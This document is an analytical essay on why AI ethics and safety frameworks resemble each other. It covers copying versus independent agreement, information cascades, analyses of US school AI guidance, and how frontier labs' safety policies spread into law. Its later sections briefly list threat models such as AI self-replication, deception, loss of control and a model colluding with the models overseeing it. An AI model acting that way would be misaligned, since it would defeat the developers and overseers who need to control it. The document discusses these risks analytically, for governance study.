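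General templates have the opposite weakness. McGee describes the *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in 2023 by the US standards agency NIST, as comprehensive but reports criticism that it is not detailed enough for particular uses. Firms then have to add the detail themselves, so their measures may still differ. Regulatory pressure on frontier AI developers is more recent. It began with the Seoul commitments and has continued with laws that require frameworks.

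### Adopting a structure for legitimacy

Organisations may adopt a policy because others expect it, whether or not it helps with their work. Meyer and Rowan (1977) made this argument in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They distinguished an organisation's daily work from its formal structure, meaning its official offices, programmes and policies. They called some parts of formal structure myths because people accept them as proper without checking whether they work. A myth in this sense may still be useful.

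Once universities trained specialists in research and development and other companies had departments for it, a company without one came under pressure to create one. Adopting an accepted structure makes an organisation look modern and responsible, and offers some protection against accusations of negligence. A company may set up an AI ethics board for similar reasons.

An adopted structure can get in the way of an organisation's work. Suppose a company announces that a committee will review every new AI system, but the committee meets monthly and the company releases new systems every week. The company can delay its products, change the rule, or keep the committee and release the systems anyway. The last option is called decoupling, in which the structure remains on paper while the work goes on as before. Outsiders have to trust that an organisation does what it says, so one that decouples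 will try to avoid close inspection, as Boxenbaum and Jonsson point out.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, found decoupling in the technology industry. They interviewed 26 current or recent AI ethics workers at technology companies in the United States. Many had introduced standard documentation, reusable tools and steps in the release process, but these often failed to change the products. The ethics staff lacked authority over product decisions and found it hard to convince colleagues of speculative harms.

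The most effective arguments for a change were that it would help the company comply with regulation or improve product quality. Ahlawat and colleagues call this "minimum viable ethics", because concerns that fit neither argument tend to get little action. A neglected risk that no law covers and no customer has noticed may therefore appear in a company's published framework and still have little influence on what it builds.

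This is much better evidence of decoupling than the newsroom policies. Only four of those 52 policies mentioned a way to enforce their rules, which makes decoupling easier but does not show that journalists ignored the rules. The interviews have their own bias, since people whose proposals were rejected may not see the reasons clearly.

Written rules can also fail without anyone intending it. Schiff and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers considered 11 ethical scenarios. Only some received the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. There was no statistically significant difference between the two groups' decisions.

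### Other reasons to publish

Organisations publish AI principles for reasons other than looking legitimate. Schiff and colleagues derived six possible motives, which can overlap, from their collection of ethics documents and earlier research. An organisation may want to benefit society or gain an advantage over others. It may be planning its own work, as Qatar was when it wrote a blueprint for its national strategy. It may be trying to influence the laws around it. Microsoft, for example, argued in *The Future Computed* (2018) that AI needed to mature before governments could write rules for it. An organisation may also want to appear responsible or to appear to be a leader, whether or not it is.

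Organisations publish AI frameworks and strategies for different reasons, some of which encourage copying more than others. Mexico's 2018 strategy described the country as the first in Latin America to join "this elite club" of nations with an AI strategy, and a government that wants to belong has good reason to write something existing members will recognise. Qatar hoped that others would see it as a role model, which is easier with a document that stands out. A company that wants to delay regulation may gain from making the same promises as its competitors, because the industry then appears to have a standard already. A wish to benefit society doesn't favour copying or originality.

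Schiff and colleagues don't estimate how common each motive is. They also caution that stated motives can differ from real ones and that divisions of a large company may have conflicting aims. Even so, their examples suggest that not all ethics documents are just public relations. The IEEE and the European Commission put a great deal of effort into theirs, and concern for the public is probably part of the reason.

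### Drafting with the same language models

Since late 2022, organisations have also been able to produce similar documents by using the same language model. Suppose risk managers at two hospitals, who have not read each other's work, ask the same model to list the main risks of AI in medicine. They may get much the same list in much the same order, and each may keep most of it. Because the model learned from existing texts, both hospitals can end up repeating older lists without copying each other.

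*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) gives a general account of how machine-generated wording enters institutions. A model produces a phrase, people select it, an institution adopts it, and it stays in use. Liapis and Panagopoulos warn that this hides where the phrase came from, which makes readers less likely to question it. A reader who sees the same list of risks at two hospitals may therefore mistake the second for independent confirmation of the first.

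Studies of other kinds of writing make this plausible. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite estimates that, by late 2024, language models had helped to write about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24% of the text in company press releases. They also cite research which found that people who wrote with a chatbot-style model produced less varied content as a group, and that AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

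None of these studies measured risk frameworks, so the idea remains a hypothesis when applied to them. It also cannot explain similarities among the ethics principles of 2016 to 2019, which organisations wrote before ChatGPT existed. Researchers could test it by having the models available in a given year draft many frameworks, then checking whether real frameworks from that year resemble the drafts more closely than older frameworks do. Records of how organisations drafted their frameworks would be better evidence, because the drafts of a model trained on older frameworks will tend to resemble those frameworks anyway.

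### How much organisations choose

A common objection is that the theory makes organisations too passive. The sociologists Schneiberg and Clemens explain that it sees action as shaped by the available forms and practices that people take for granted. Economists and many political scientists assume instead that people pursue their own interests within the rules they face. Their view seems more natural for a large AI company, whose lawyers and researchers could write their own list of risks.

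Defenders of the theory can reply that organisations choose what to borrow and adapt it. The bank that Still and Strang studied was selective about whom it imitated. European lawmakers adopted most of the OECD's revised definition but moved the points about autonomy and adaptiveness into the main sentence. Boxenbaum and Jonsson note that when American employment law required companies to treat workers more equally, the companies had considerable influence over what counted as compliance.

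Individual employees also matter. Ahlawat and colleagues describe AI ethics staff as "institutional entrepreneurs", who try to change an organisation from within by building alliances and presenting their proposals in terms managers already accept. In slides for a lecture on the 1983 article, Powell (2023) himself listed symbolic conformity and non-conformity as possible effects alongside isomorphism.

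Organisations under pressure to copy may conform, pretend to conform or refuse. Allowing for all three responses makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because almost any outcome fits it unless researchers predict in advance which organisations will respond in which way. It also makes it harder to determine why a risk is neglected. If the source framework covers a risk and the borrower's does not, someone probably decided to leave it out or failed to notice it. Copying could explain the omission only if the source omits the risk too, and even then the borrower may have considered the risk and rejected it.

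## Telling independent agreement from copying

A list of AI risks that ten organisations share may reflect ten independent opinions or only one, depending on whether they copied it. Anthropologists faced the same difficulty, now known as Galton's problem, in the 1880s.

### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study of which marriage customs go together, and why, among about 350 peoples. In the published version, *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions*, he reported that more than 30 peoples named a father after his child, as in "father of Mary". Among 22 of these peoples, husbands also lived with their wives' families, although chance would have produced only about 11 such cases. Tylor concluded that the two customs were connected.

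Francis Galton, a statistician who heard the talk, objected that some of these peoples might have borrowed their customs from each other or inherited them from a common ancestor. He regarded traits from a common source as copies of the original, according to *Parasites and politics*, a paper on cross-cultural statistics. If 12 of the 22 peoples had inherited both customs from one ancestral people, for example, Tylor would have had only 11 separate cases and much weaker evidence.

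Researchers still make this mistake. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, simulated 236 nations with two traits that had no effect on each other, but made neighbouring nations similar. An ordinary statistical test should show a false link about 5% of the time. When neighbours were very similar, it showed one up to 77% of the time. The team also repeated 12 published comparisons of real nations, allowing for how close the nations were in geography and language. Half of the results were then compatible with no link.

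AI documents can draw on common sources too. A survey of ethics guidelines can correctly report that 81% of documents mention fairness even if many of them copied the word, but it is a mistake to treat each of those documents as an independent judgment that fairness is important.

### Six explanations for the same list

Two organisations can end up with the same risk on their lists for at least six reasons. The example in the table is the risk that hiring software discriminates against women.

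| Explanation | What happened | What the second list adds as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem | Each organisation tested its own software and found the bias | A lot, because each made its own check |
| Same evidence | Both read the same study of hiring software | Little, because an error in the study would mislead both |
| Learning | The second organisation asked the first for its reasons and found them convincing | Something, if it would have rejected bad reasons |
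| Imitation | The second organisation copied the first because it is respected | Almost nothing |
| Common source | Both filled in the same template | Almost nothing, unless they checked the template |
| Compulsion | A law required both to list the risk | Nothing about their own views, though the lawmakers may have had good evidence |

DiMaggio and Powell describe coercive pressure, which corresponds to compulsion, and mimetic pressure, which corresponds to imitation. Professional norms can produce agreement through shared evidence or a common source.

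Diffusion includes learning, which can improve the second list, so a list shaped by diffusion may still have value. Several explanations can also apply to one document. A hospital may cover privacy because the law requires it, take the wording from a template, and add a risk that its own staff discovered. Tracing each item's source therefore makes more sense than labeling the whole document independent or copied.

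### The effective number of documents

Sources are usually only partly dependent on one another, and a group of them can be treated as equivalent to a smaller number of fully independent sources. Clemen and Winkler worked this out for sources with correlated errors in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985).

Suppose that *n* experts estimate the same quantity. Their errors have the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0, one expert's error reveals nothing about another's, and if *r* is 1, they all make the same error. The average of their estimates has an error variance of

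(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The average of *m* independent experts has an error variance of σ²/*m*. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, a paper on agreement between judges, explains that Clemen and Winkler set the two variances equal and solved for the number of independent experts. The result is

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The 84 ethics guidelines that Jobin and colleagues reviewed are equivalent to 84 / (1 + 83 × 0.1) = 84 / 9.3, or about 9 independent documents, if the correlation is 0.1. At a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to 84 / 25.9, or about 3.

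Collecting more documents barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. If *r* were 0.1, the 200 documents in the survey by Corrêa and colleagues would be worth 9.6 independent ones, and the last 116 of them would add only about half a document's worth of evidence. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) calls it surprising how little another correlated expert usually contributes.

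These values of *r* are assumptions, because nobody has measured the correlation for AI guidelines, but a simple case suggests that 0.1 is not extreme. If the 84 documents fell into 12 families of seven, with identical errors within each family and independent errors across families, each document would share its errors with six of the other 83. The average correlation would be only 6/83, or 0.07, and the effective number would be 12. Some groups of experts are much more alike. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, mentions research that found an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts. If the errors in the 84 guidelines were that strongly correlated, the guidelines would be worth fewer than two independent documents.

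*r* is the correlation between the documents' errors, not the amount of agreement between them. If 84 thermometers in a room at 20°C all show 20°C, they agree perfectly but may still be independent. If they all show 22°C because they came from one faulty batch, they are dependent. Similarly, guidelines may all list privacy because AI really does threaten privacy, and this agreement isn't evidence against their independence.

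To estimate *r* for risk lists, a researcher would have to identify their errors, such as serious risks left out or trivial ones included. That requires some agreement about what a correct list contains, which does not exist. Risk lists also can't be averaged the way numerical estimates can. The formula therefore shows how quickly dependence reduces the value of a large sample, but researchers can't use it to calculate how many independent opinions the 84 guidelines contain.

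### Information cascades

Copying can be sensible for each organisation and still leave all of them with the wrong answer. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how, using a model in which people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has some private information and can see what earlier people chose, but not why.

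Suppose organisations decide in turn whether to list a certain risk, and that the risk does belong on the list. Each investigates privately and has a 70% chance of reaching the right answer. The first organisation has nothing else to go on, so it follows its own finding. The second can infer the first's finding from the first's list. It makes the same choice if its own finding agrees, and flips a coin if the two conflict, because the evidence is then evenly balanced.

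| First two organisations | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both list the risk | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) | 0.595 |
| Both leave it out | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) | 0.195 |
| They make different choices | 1 − 0.595 − 0.195 | 0.210 |

If the first two organisations made the same choice, the third should copy them even if its own investigation supports the opposite choice, because their two choices together are stronger evidence than its one finding. The fourth organisation then can't learn from the third's list what the third found, so it is in the same position and copies too, as does every later organisation, in what is called an information cascade. If the first two made different choices, those choices cancel out and the third organisation is in the same position as the first.

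Since a split only restarts the process, the chance that a cascade settles on the wrong answer is 0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%. An organisation that ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so the hundredth organisation in the queue does only slightly better than the first. If 21 organisations had each published their own finding independently, the majority would have been wrong less than 3% of the time. Copying loses this accuracy because most organisations' own findings stay private. There is also little time to prevent a cascade, since the chance that one has begun is 79% after two organisations and 96% after four.

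A group can do worse when the first organisation is better informed than the rest. If everyone knows that the first is right 72% of the time and the others only 70%, all the others will defer to it. The whole group is then wrong 28% of the time, compared with 25% when all are equally well informed.

Cascades are also fragile because they rest on so few findings. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public announcement can break a cascade even if the announcement is less reliable than a single person's private information. They describe a possible example in a New Mexico village, where the share of growers using a new variety of corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 after the villagers decided the corn tasted worse. Conformity that depends on a law or technical standard would not normally collapse so easily.

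Some of the model's assumptions fit the writing of AI frameworks. Organisations publish at different times, so later writers can read what earlier ones chose. Many also have private information, such as a company's tests of its own models or a hospital's record of errors. A ministry that relies on published reports may have much less of it.

Other assumptions in the model fit AI frameworks badly. People in the model see only what others did, but people who write AI documents often explain their choices and meet at conferences. If a company publishes its test results, later writers can weigh them directly. The model also leaves out any penalty for being different or benefit from being the same. Yet developers covered by California's Senate Bill 53 must address certain topics, and safety measures may work better when competitors adopt them too. Each person in the model also decides only once,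 while organisations revise their frameworks.

The model works best for yes-or-no choices. When people can adjust their choices by small amounts, each adjustment reveals a little of what they know, and the group generally reaches the right answer, according to a 1991 study that Bikhchandani and colleagues cite. A cascade therefore more plausibly explains whether a risk appears on a list than how much space it gets.

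### Common features and rare ones

A shared rare topic is much better evidence of copying than a shared common one. Suppose a fraction *f* of organisations would include a given topic if they wrote independently. Two independent lists would both include it with probability *f*². If the second organisation copied the first, both lists would include it with probability *f*. Finding the topic on both lists is therefore 1/*f* times as likely under copying as under independence.

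The shares that Jobin and colleagues found give a rough guide to how strongly a match between two lists suggests copying. Transparency appeared in 87% of their documents, so a match on it is only 1.15 times as likely if one list copied the other as if the two were written independently. Solidarity appeared in 7%, so a match on it is about 14 times as likely under copying. These ratios are approximate because the shares may already reflect copying.

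The same reasoning applies to omissions. If 93% of independent writers would leave out solidarity, two lists are 1/0.93, or 1.08, times as likely to both omit it if one copied the other as if they were written independently. Two lists that omit the same rarely mentioned risk therefore provide hardly any evidence of copying.

Public AI registers, in which governments list the AI systems they use, show why shared features aren't always evidence of copying. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares the fields that 16 national and international registers ask agencies to fill in. All 16 have fields for the system's name and the organisation responsible. A register would be of little use without these, so people designing registers independently would probably include both. Only the United States register has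 a field for how people can appeal against a decision. If another government added that field with the same unusual wording, copying would be a much better explanation than independent design.

Das and Guha warn that similarity alone cannot establish borrowing. To identify how a design spread, researchers need evidence linking its adopters, such as a shared template, technical assistance, membership of the same professional network, or policymakers' accounts of their decisions.

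### Testing for shared text

Researchers can test for traces of such relationships in several ways, and they have applied most of these tests to the AI guidance for schools in 35 US states and Puerto Rico. The 36 documents that Memon and colleagues collected range from 2 to 408 pages and total 1,539 pages.

The simplest test is to look for shared word sequences, such as the 6,239 ten-word phrases in the school guidance. Separate writers rarely produce long identical passages by chance. Wyoming's guidance repeats TeachAI's template almost word for word, so that text was clearly borrowed.

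The total of 6,239 is harder to interpret, partly because some matches have causes other than copying. Two states that both write "Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act" share four ten-word phrases just by naming two federal laws. The study also gives no baseline, such as the number of matches among documents on a similar subject whose writers had no contact.

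Shared text doesn't show who copied whom. Utah and West Virginia both adapted TeachAI's template, so their documents would match each other even if neither state had read the other's guidance. The researchers had the template and could compare it with both documents. Without the original, two adaptations of the same text can easily look like a source and its copy.

A search for exact phrases misses paraphrased copying. Measuring sentence similarity can help. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences that have similar meanings, and a program then scores how alike the lists are, up to a maximum of 1. Memon and colleagues required a score of at least 0.98 for the 88 nearly identical sentences in the school guidance, and used a threshold of 0.80 for close paraphrases. A lower threshold catches more disguised copying, but it also picks up sentences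 that different people might well write on their own, such as "Teachers should check AI output for errors."

Neither method detects borrowed categories if the writer describes them in new sentences. A low similarity score also doesn't show that two writers worked separately. Manikonda and Outlaw (2026), in *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment?*, collected AI policies from 130 US universities and found eight business schools with policies of their own. Six of the eight differed from their university's policy. Those six schools could easily have read that policy, but they wrote more about teaching and less about managing risk than their universities did.

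### Following citations

Citations show the influence that writers chose to acknowledge and its direction. In the school guidance, 21 of the 36 jurisdictions cite at least one other state, with 61 citations in total. Many of these citations are to Oregon, North Carolina and Washington, which were among the first to publish. But publishing early did not guarantee many citations, since California published a month after Oregon and only four states cite it.

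Only eight of the 61 citations are explicit adoptions. North Carolina and Ohio, for instance, built on Washington's model for how students should use AI, and North Dakota built on North Carolina's plan for introducing it. The rest of the citations just refer readers to another state's work.

The number of adoptions depends on how the researchers read each passage. One person classified all the citations, and counted two of the eight adoptions as ordinary references until a second reading. The study's first author helped write Washington's guidance, as the paper discloses. This probably did not affect the result much, since an adoption counted only if the citing document made it explicit, in words such as "adapted from".

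Citations miss unacknowledged borrowing, and they can also suggest influence where there was none, because a writer may add a respected source to the reference list after finishing the text. Counting citations also runs into Galton's problem, because the cited sources may not be independent of one another. TeachAI appears in 28 of the 36 documents, and two other non-profit organisations, Code.org and Digital Promise, appear in 16 each. Code.org helped to launch TeachAI, and all three co-wrote TeachAI's toolkit for schools, so they are not three separate sources.

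### Looking at dates

Dates can rule out some explanations, since nobody can copy a document that does not exist yet. They may also provide weak evidence of copying. If governments copy whatever is current, documents written around the same time should resemble each other more than documents written years apart.

Das and Guha tested this on AI registers. For every pair of registers, they divided the number of fields found in both by the number found in at least one, so identical designs score 1. The 82 pairs of registers adopted within two years of each other averaged 0.540, and the other 38 averaged 0.504. To see whether chance could explain the difference, they repeatedly shuffled the adoption dates among the registers. About 18% of the shuffles produced a difference at least as large, so the result is not good evidence that designs spread in this way.

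They found no clear regional grouping either. Chile and Colombia have the most similar registers, at 0.85, but Mexico's register is almost as similar to a repository that covers Europe, at 0.83.

A negative result from 16 registers cannot rule out copying. One government may copy another's design five years later, and in this test that would count as evidence against copying. A positive result would also have been ambiguous, because one event can prompt several governments to act at once.

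Dates are less useful for the school guidance because Memon and colleagues analysed only the latest version of each document. Oregon published first, in August 2023, but the version in the study dates from June 2026. If a passage in it matches another state's guidance, either state could have copied the other. Older versions would help settle this, but 72% of the documents include no version history.

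### Checking for local need

If officials write guidance for their own schools, its content should reflect local conditions. For example, states with many pupils still learning English should be more likely to discuss those pupils. Guidance that ignores such differences may follow a shared template.

Memon and colleagues made 16 comparisons between the documents' coverage and characteristics of the states, including their pupils, school spending, internet access and politics. Only one showed a statistically significant link. States whose documents discuss tribal or Indigenous communities have a median Native enrolment of 10.3%, compared with 0.4% in the others (*p* = 0.001). A result that strong would rarely occur by chance, even in 16 comparisons. However, it rests on just five states, and Alaska, where many pupils are Native, is not among them.

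| Group | Median share in states that discuss the group | Median share in other states | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native pupils | 10.3% | 0.4% | 0.001 |
| Rural population | 16.6% | 28.1% | 0.18 |
| English learners | 9.4% | 7.3% | 0.35 |
| Pupils with disabilities | 15.2% | 16.6% | 0.83 |

The difference in the rural figures is even the opposite of what one would expect from local need, though it could easily be due to chance.

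These results are consistent with copying, but they don't show that it happened. With only 36 documents, the tests can detect only large differences, and some comparisons are between groups of very different sizes. For example, 33 documents cover training for teachers, so any link between training and school spending depends on the three that don't. The coding also records only whether a document mentions a group, not how much it says. A state with many rural schools might devote ten pages to them and another state one sentence, but both would be coded the same way.

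Officials can also neglect local conditions without copying anyone. They may want guidance that suits every district, or may leave the details to schools. Some needs, such as complying with federal privacy law, hardly vary from state to state.

### How far the school guidance was copied

Some results count against widespread copying. The documents cite 328 different sources, and 219 of these, or two thirds, appear in only one state's guidance. On average, two states share about one in eight of their combined sources, and states in the same region are no more alike than states far apart. No AI-specific framework appears in more than eight documents.

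However, the two-thirds figure makes the states look more independent than they are, because it gives a source used once the same weight as one used 28 times. Counting each state's use of each source separately gives 898 uses, and the 219 unique sources account for only 24% of them. A state can also copy the outline of its guidance from one template and still cite 18 sources that no other state uses.

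The lists of contributors also suggest local work. Of the 491 people whose employers are known, 71% worked for schools, school districts or state education departments, and only 8% for non-profit organisations. These people knew their schools, but the lists can't show whether they wrote the guidance from scratch or edited a template.

A few states clearly reused text, many relied on the same federal laws and the same small group of non-profits, and most also found their own material. Memon and colleagues call the states interdependent, which seems right, but their data do not show how much of any state's list of concerns came from someone else.

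This matters for newer harms, which an older template may not cover. Half of the documents discuss deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and 22% discuss AI companions (chatbots that act as friends or partners), while 97% cover data privacy. Most of the documents that mention deepfakes or companions were published or updated in 2026, so the others may omit these harms because their writers followed older guidance or because they finished before the harms attracted much attention.

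Wyoming, West Virginia and Utah are known to have reused TeachAI's text, yet all three discuss deepfakes, and West Virginia also discusses AI companions. This does not fit the idea that borrowing keeps newer harms out. But three states are too few to support a general conclusion, since three documents picked at random from the 36 would all mention deepfakes about one time in nine. A better test would compare successive versions of each state's guidance and of the template to see whether states added deepfakes before or after TeachAI did.

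## How frontier AI companies came to list the same dangers

Frontier safety frameworks are easier to trace than school guidance because only about a dozen companies had published one by the end of 2025, most versions are dated, and the first company to publish named its main source.

### The first policy and its source

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy drew on an idea from METR, although Anthropic published first. The policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out what such a policy should contain. When Anthropic announced its policy, it credited ARC Evals, which became METR that December, with originating the broader framework "which inspired our approach". It also thanked the group for its expertise in testing whether models can act autonomously.

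A small group of people was behind the idea of responsible scaling policies. METR credits Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with much of the content and design, and thanks Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with the framing. METR had been consulting several parties about such policies, and pointed to statements on responsible scaling by a California state senator and Britain's technology secretary, so some politicians knew of the idea before most companies had adopted it.

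METR wanted each developer to state in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous for its current protections. If a model developed those abilities, the developer would stop building more capable models until the protections were adequate. METR expected this to appeal both to people who wanted a halt to AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry, because development would pause only if dangerous abilities appeared. Companies therefore had a good reason to adopt the scheme even without pressure to imitate each other.

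METR worked through two examples. In one, AI helps terrorists make a biological weapon. In the other, an AI system can acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles, which METR calls autonomous replication and adaptation. Several companies had already promised the White House that they would test their models for self-replication.

Anthropic said it also based its policy on the US government's biosafety levels, which prescribe stricter precautions for more dangerous pathogens. Level 1 of its AI Safety Levels is for systems that pose no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Level 2 is for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, and Anthropic placed its own models there in 2023. Level 3 is for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some autonomy. Anthropic left levels 4 and above undefined because they were too far from existing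 systems.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for policies of this kind and said it hoped all frontier developers would adopt one. Its chief executive then told an international audience, in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, that Anthropic's own policy was a response to the difficulty of measuring risk in a technology whose computing power was growing eightfold each year.

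### The structure they share

A typical framework has five steps, which are easiest to follow for a single danger such as biological weapons.

1. The company describes how the harm could come about. For example, someone with basic training in biology might follow a model's advice and produce a known pathogen. This description is called a threat model.
2. It sets a capability threshold at the point where that story becomes plausible. OpenAI's "High" threshold is meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021.
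3. It tests whether the model has reached the threshold. When Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it ran trials of how much the model helped novices.
4. If the model has reached the threshold, the company adds safeguards. Some stop users from getting dangerous help, for instance by training the model to refuse. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who has them can run the model without the company's controls.
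5. If the safeguards are not ready, the company halts the model's release or its further development.

METR's 2023 proposal had five components that correspond fairly closely to elements METR later counted in the 12 policies published by December 2025.

| Component METR proposed in 2023 | Similar element in the later policies | Policies with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Capability thresholds | 9 |
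| Protections | Security for model weights | 11 |
| Protections | Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Evaluation | A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Evaluation | Tests that bring out a model's full ability | 7 |
| Response | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Response | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Accountability | Internal or external oversight | 12 |

METR wrote both the proposal and the comparison, so the match is less impressive than it looks. Researchers who count the features they once recommended will tend to find a resemblance, and may overlook features they never thought of. The table also shows uneven adoption. All 12 companies promise some form of oversight, which requires little of them, but only eight say when they would stop developing a model.

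### How the structure spread between companies

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in late 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. METR's excerpts from these two documents contain no acknowledgement like Anthropic's, so any borrowing has to be inferred. The companies use different names for similar things, such as Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" and OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" thresholds.

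One unusual clause makes a connection more likely. In 2023 METR suggested that a developer might continue development despite the danger if its rivals were doing so, provided that it admitted this openly and had campaigned hard for regulation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes similar clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. Anthropic may reconsider its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards, but must then stay more cautious than that developer and call for regulation. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in a similar situation if it says so publicly and remains more protective than its competitor. Both companies belonged to the Forum, an industry body whose other members at the time were Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

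Competition gives every company a reason to want such an exit, so the exit alone is weak evidence of copying. The conditions attached to it are better evidence, because companies working separately could easily have chosen different ones.

Anthropic and Microsoft also share some wording. Both give "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains" and "developing complex malware" as examples of dangerous cyber ability. (A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) Two security teams working separately would probably not choose both phrases and put them in the same order, even if both thought of malware. We can't tell from the match which company wrote the phrases first, or whether both took them from somewhere else.

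Some companies cite a common source in their frameworks. Google DeepMind aligns its security levels with a framework from RAND, an American research organisation, and Magic, which develops coding models, bases its security measures on a RAND report.

In May 2024 the Seoul commitments gave companies another reason to use the same structure. Signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. METR had three policies to compare in August 2024 and 12 by December 2025. A company that published after Seoul might have included thresholds because it had promised to. The commitments explain less well why companies listed the same dangers, because they let each company decide which risks were severe.

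### From company policies to law

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. It names four risks that companies that sign it must consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, including through self-replication, deception or AI systems that improve themselves
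- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

For each risk, the Code requires companies to define tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. These tiers are capability thresholds under another name. METR prints the Code beside the companies' policies, which shows the resemblance but not who proposed what. The regulator may also have influenced the companies. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's policy uses the heading "Harmful Manipulation", two months after the Code used the same term.

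California's Senate Bill 53 turns more of the companies' practice into law by requiring developers to address thresholds and the security of unreleased models, but it does not set the thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that California penalises developers for failing to follow their own frameworks, not for falling short of a shared standard.

The law counts an event as a catastrophe only if a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. New York's RAISE Act uses the same cut-offs for deaths, injuries and damage.

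These dangers closely resemble those in the company policies, but the amount of harm needed for a "catastrophe" changed greatly. Anthropic (2023) gave thousands of deaths as one example when it defined catastrophic risk in its first policy. The Frontier Model Forum refers to severe harm to many people and cites the United Kingdom's National Risk Register for comparison.

| Source | Harm to people | Or economic damage |
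|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first policy | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| UK National Risk Register | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds |
| Frontier Model Forum | Severe harm to many people | Tens of billions of dollars |
| Senate Bill 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion |

A single cyberattack by an AI system that killed nobody but destroyed $5 billion of property would count as a catastrophe under California law, yet it would fall far below the scale of Anthropic's original examples. Lawmakers may well have taken the kinds of danger from existing frameworks, but they evidently decided for themselves how large a catastrophe had to be.

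### The White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) summarises it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The text contained four commitments and no dates, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

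The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. They must have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

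The roadmaps deal with familiar dangers in cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The controls must also monitor whether models use digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways", which is the familiar concern about autonomy.

The accord should not count as six new, independent endorsements of this list, because the companies signed one text and at least five of them had already published frameworks about the same dangers. It does show that the US government now accepts much the same priorities, although the companies' commitments remain voluntary.

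### What the twelve policies list

METR also recorded the threat models in each policy. Sorting them into broader groups gives the following totals.

| Threat model | Policies, out of 12 | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons, often with radiological and nuclear ones | 11 | All except Cohere |
| Cyberattack | 10 | All except Naver and Cohere |
| Automated AI research | 6 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Amazon |
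| Misalignment, loss of control or self-replication | 4 | Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, xAI |
| Manipulation | 2 | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |
| Illegal discrimination | 2 | Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Multi-agent risk | 0 | None |
| Concentration of power | 0 | None |

Automated AI research is a concern because AI systems that do the work of researchers could advance AI capabilities faster than people can add safeguards. Misalignment means a system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

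Some of these totals depend on how one reads the labels. Cohere lists malware, which would raise the cyberattack total to 11 if counted, and Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" could count as a form of loss of control. Meta considers automated research in its evaluations, but only as something that could make other dangers worse.

The two zeros are more reliable, although METR's list covers only the main threat models and a policy may mention other risks in passing. OpenAI's framework, for example, includes research categories, which are dangers the company studies but has not yet set thresholds for. One of these, undermining safeguards, includes the possibility that a model colludes with the models overseeing it. That is a multi-agent risk, but it appears only as an example within a broader category, and nothing in that category triggers a safeguard.

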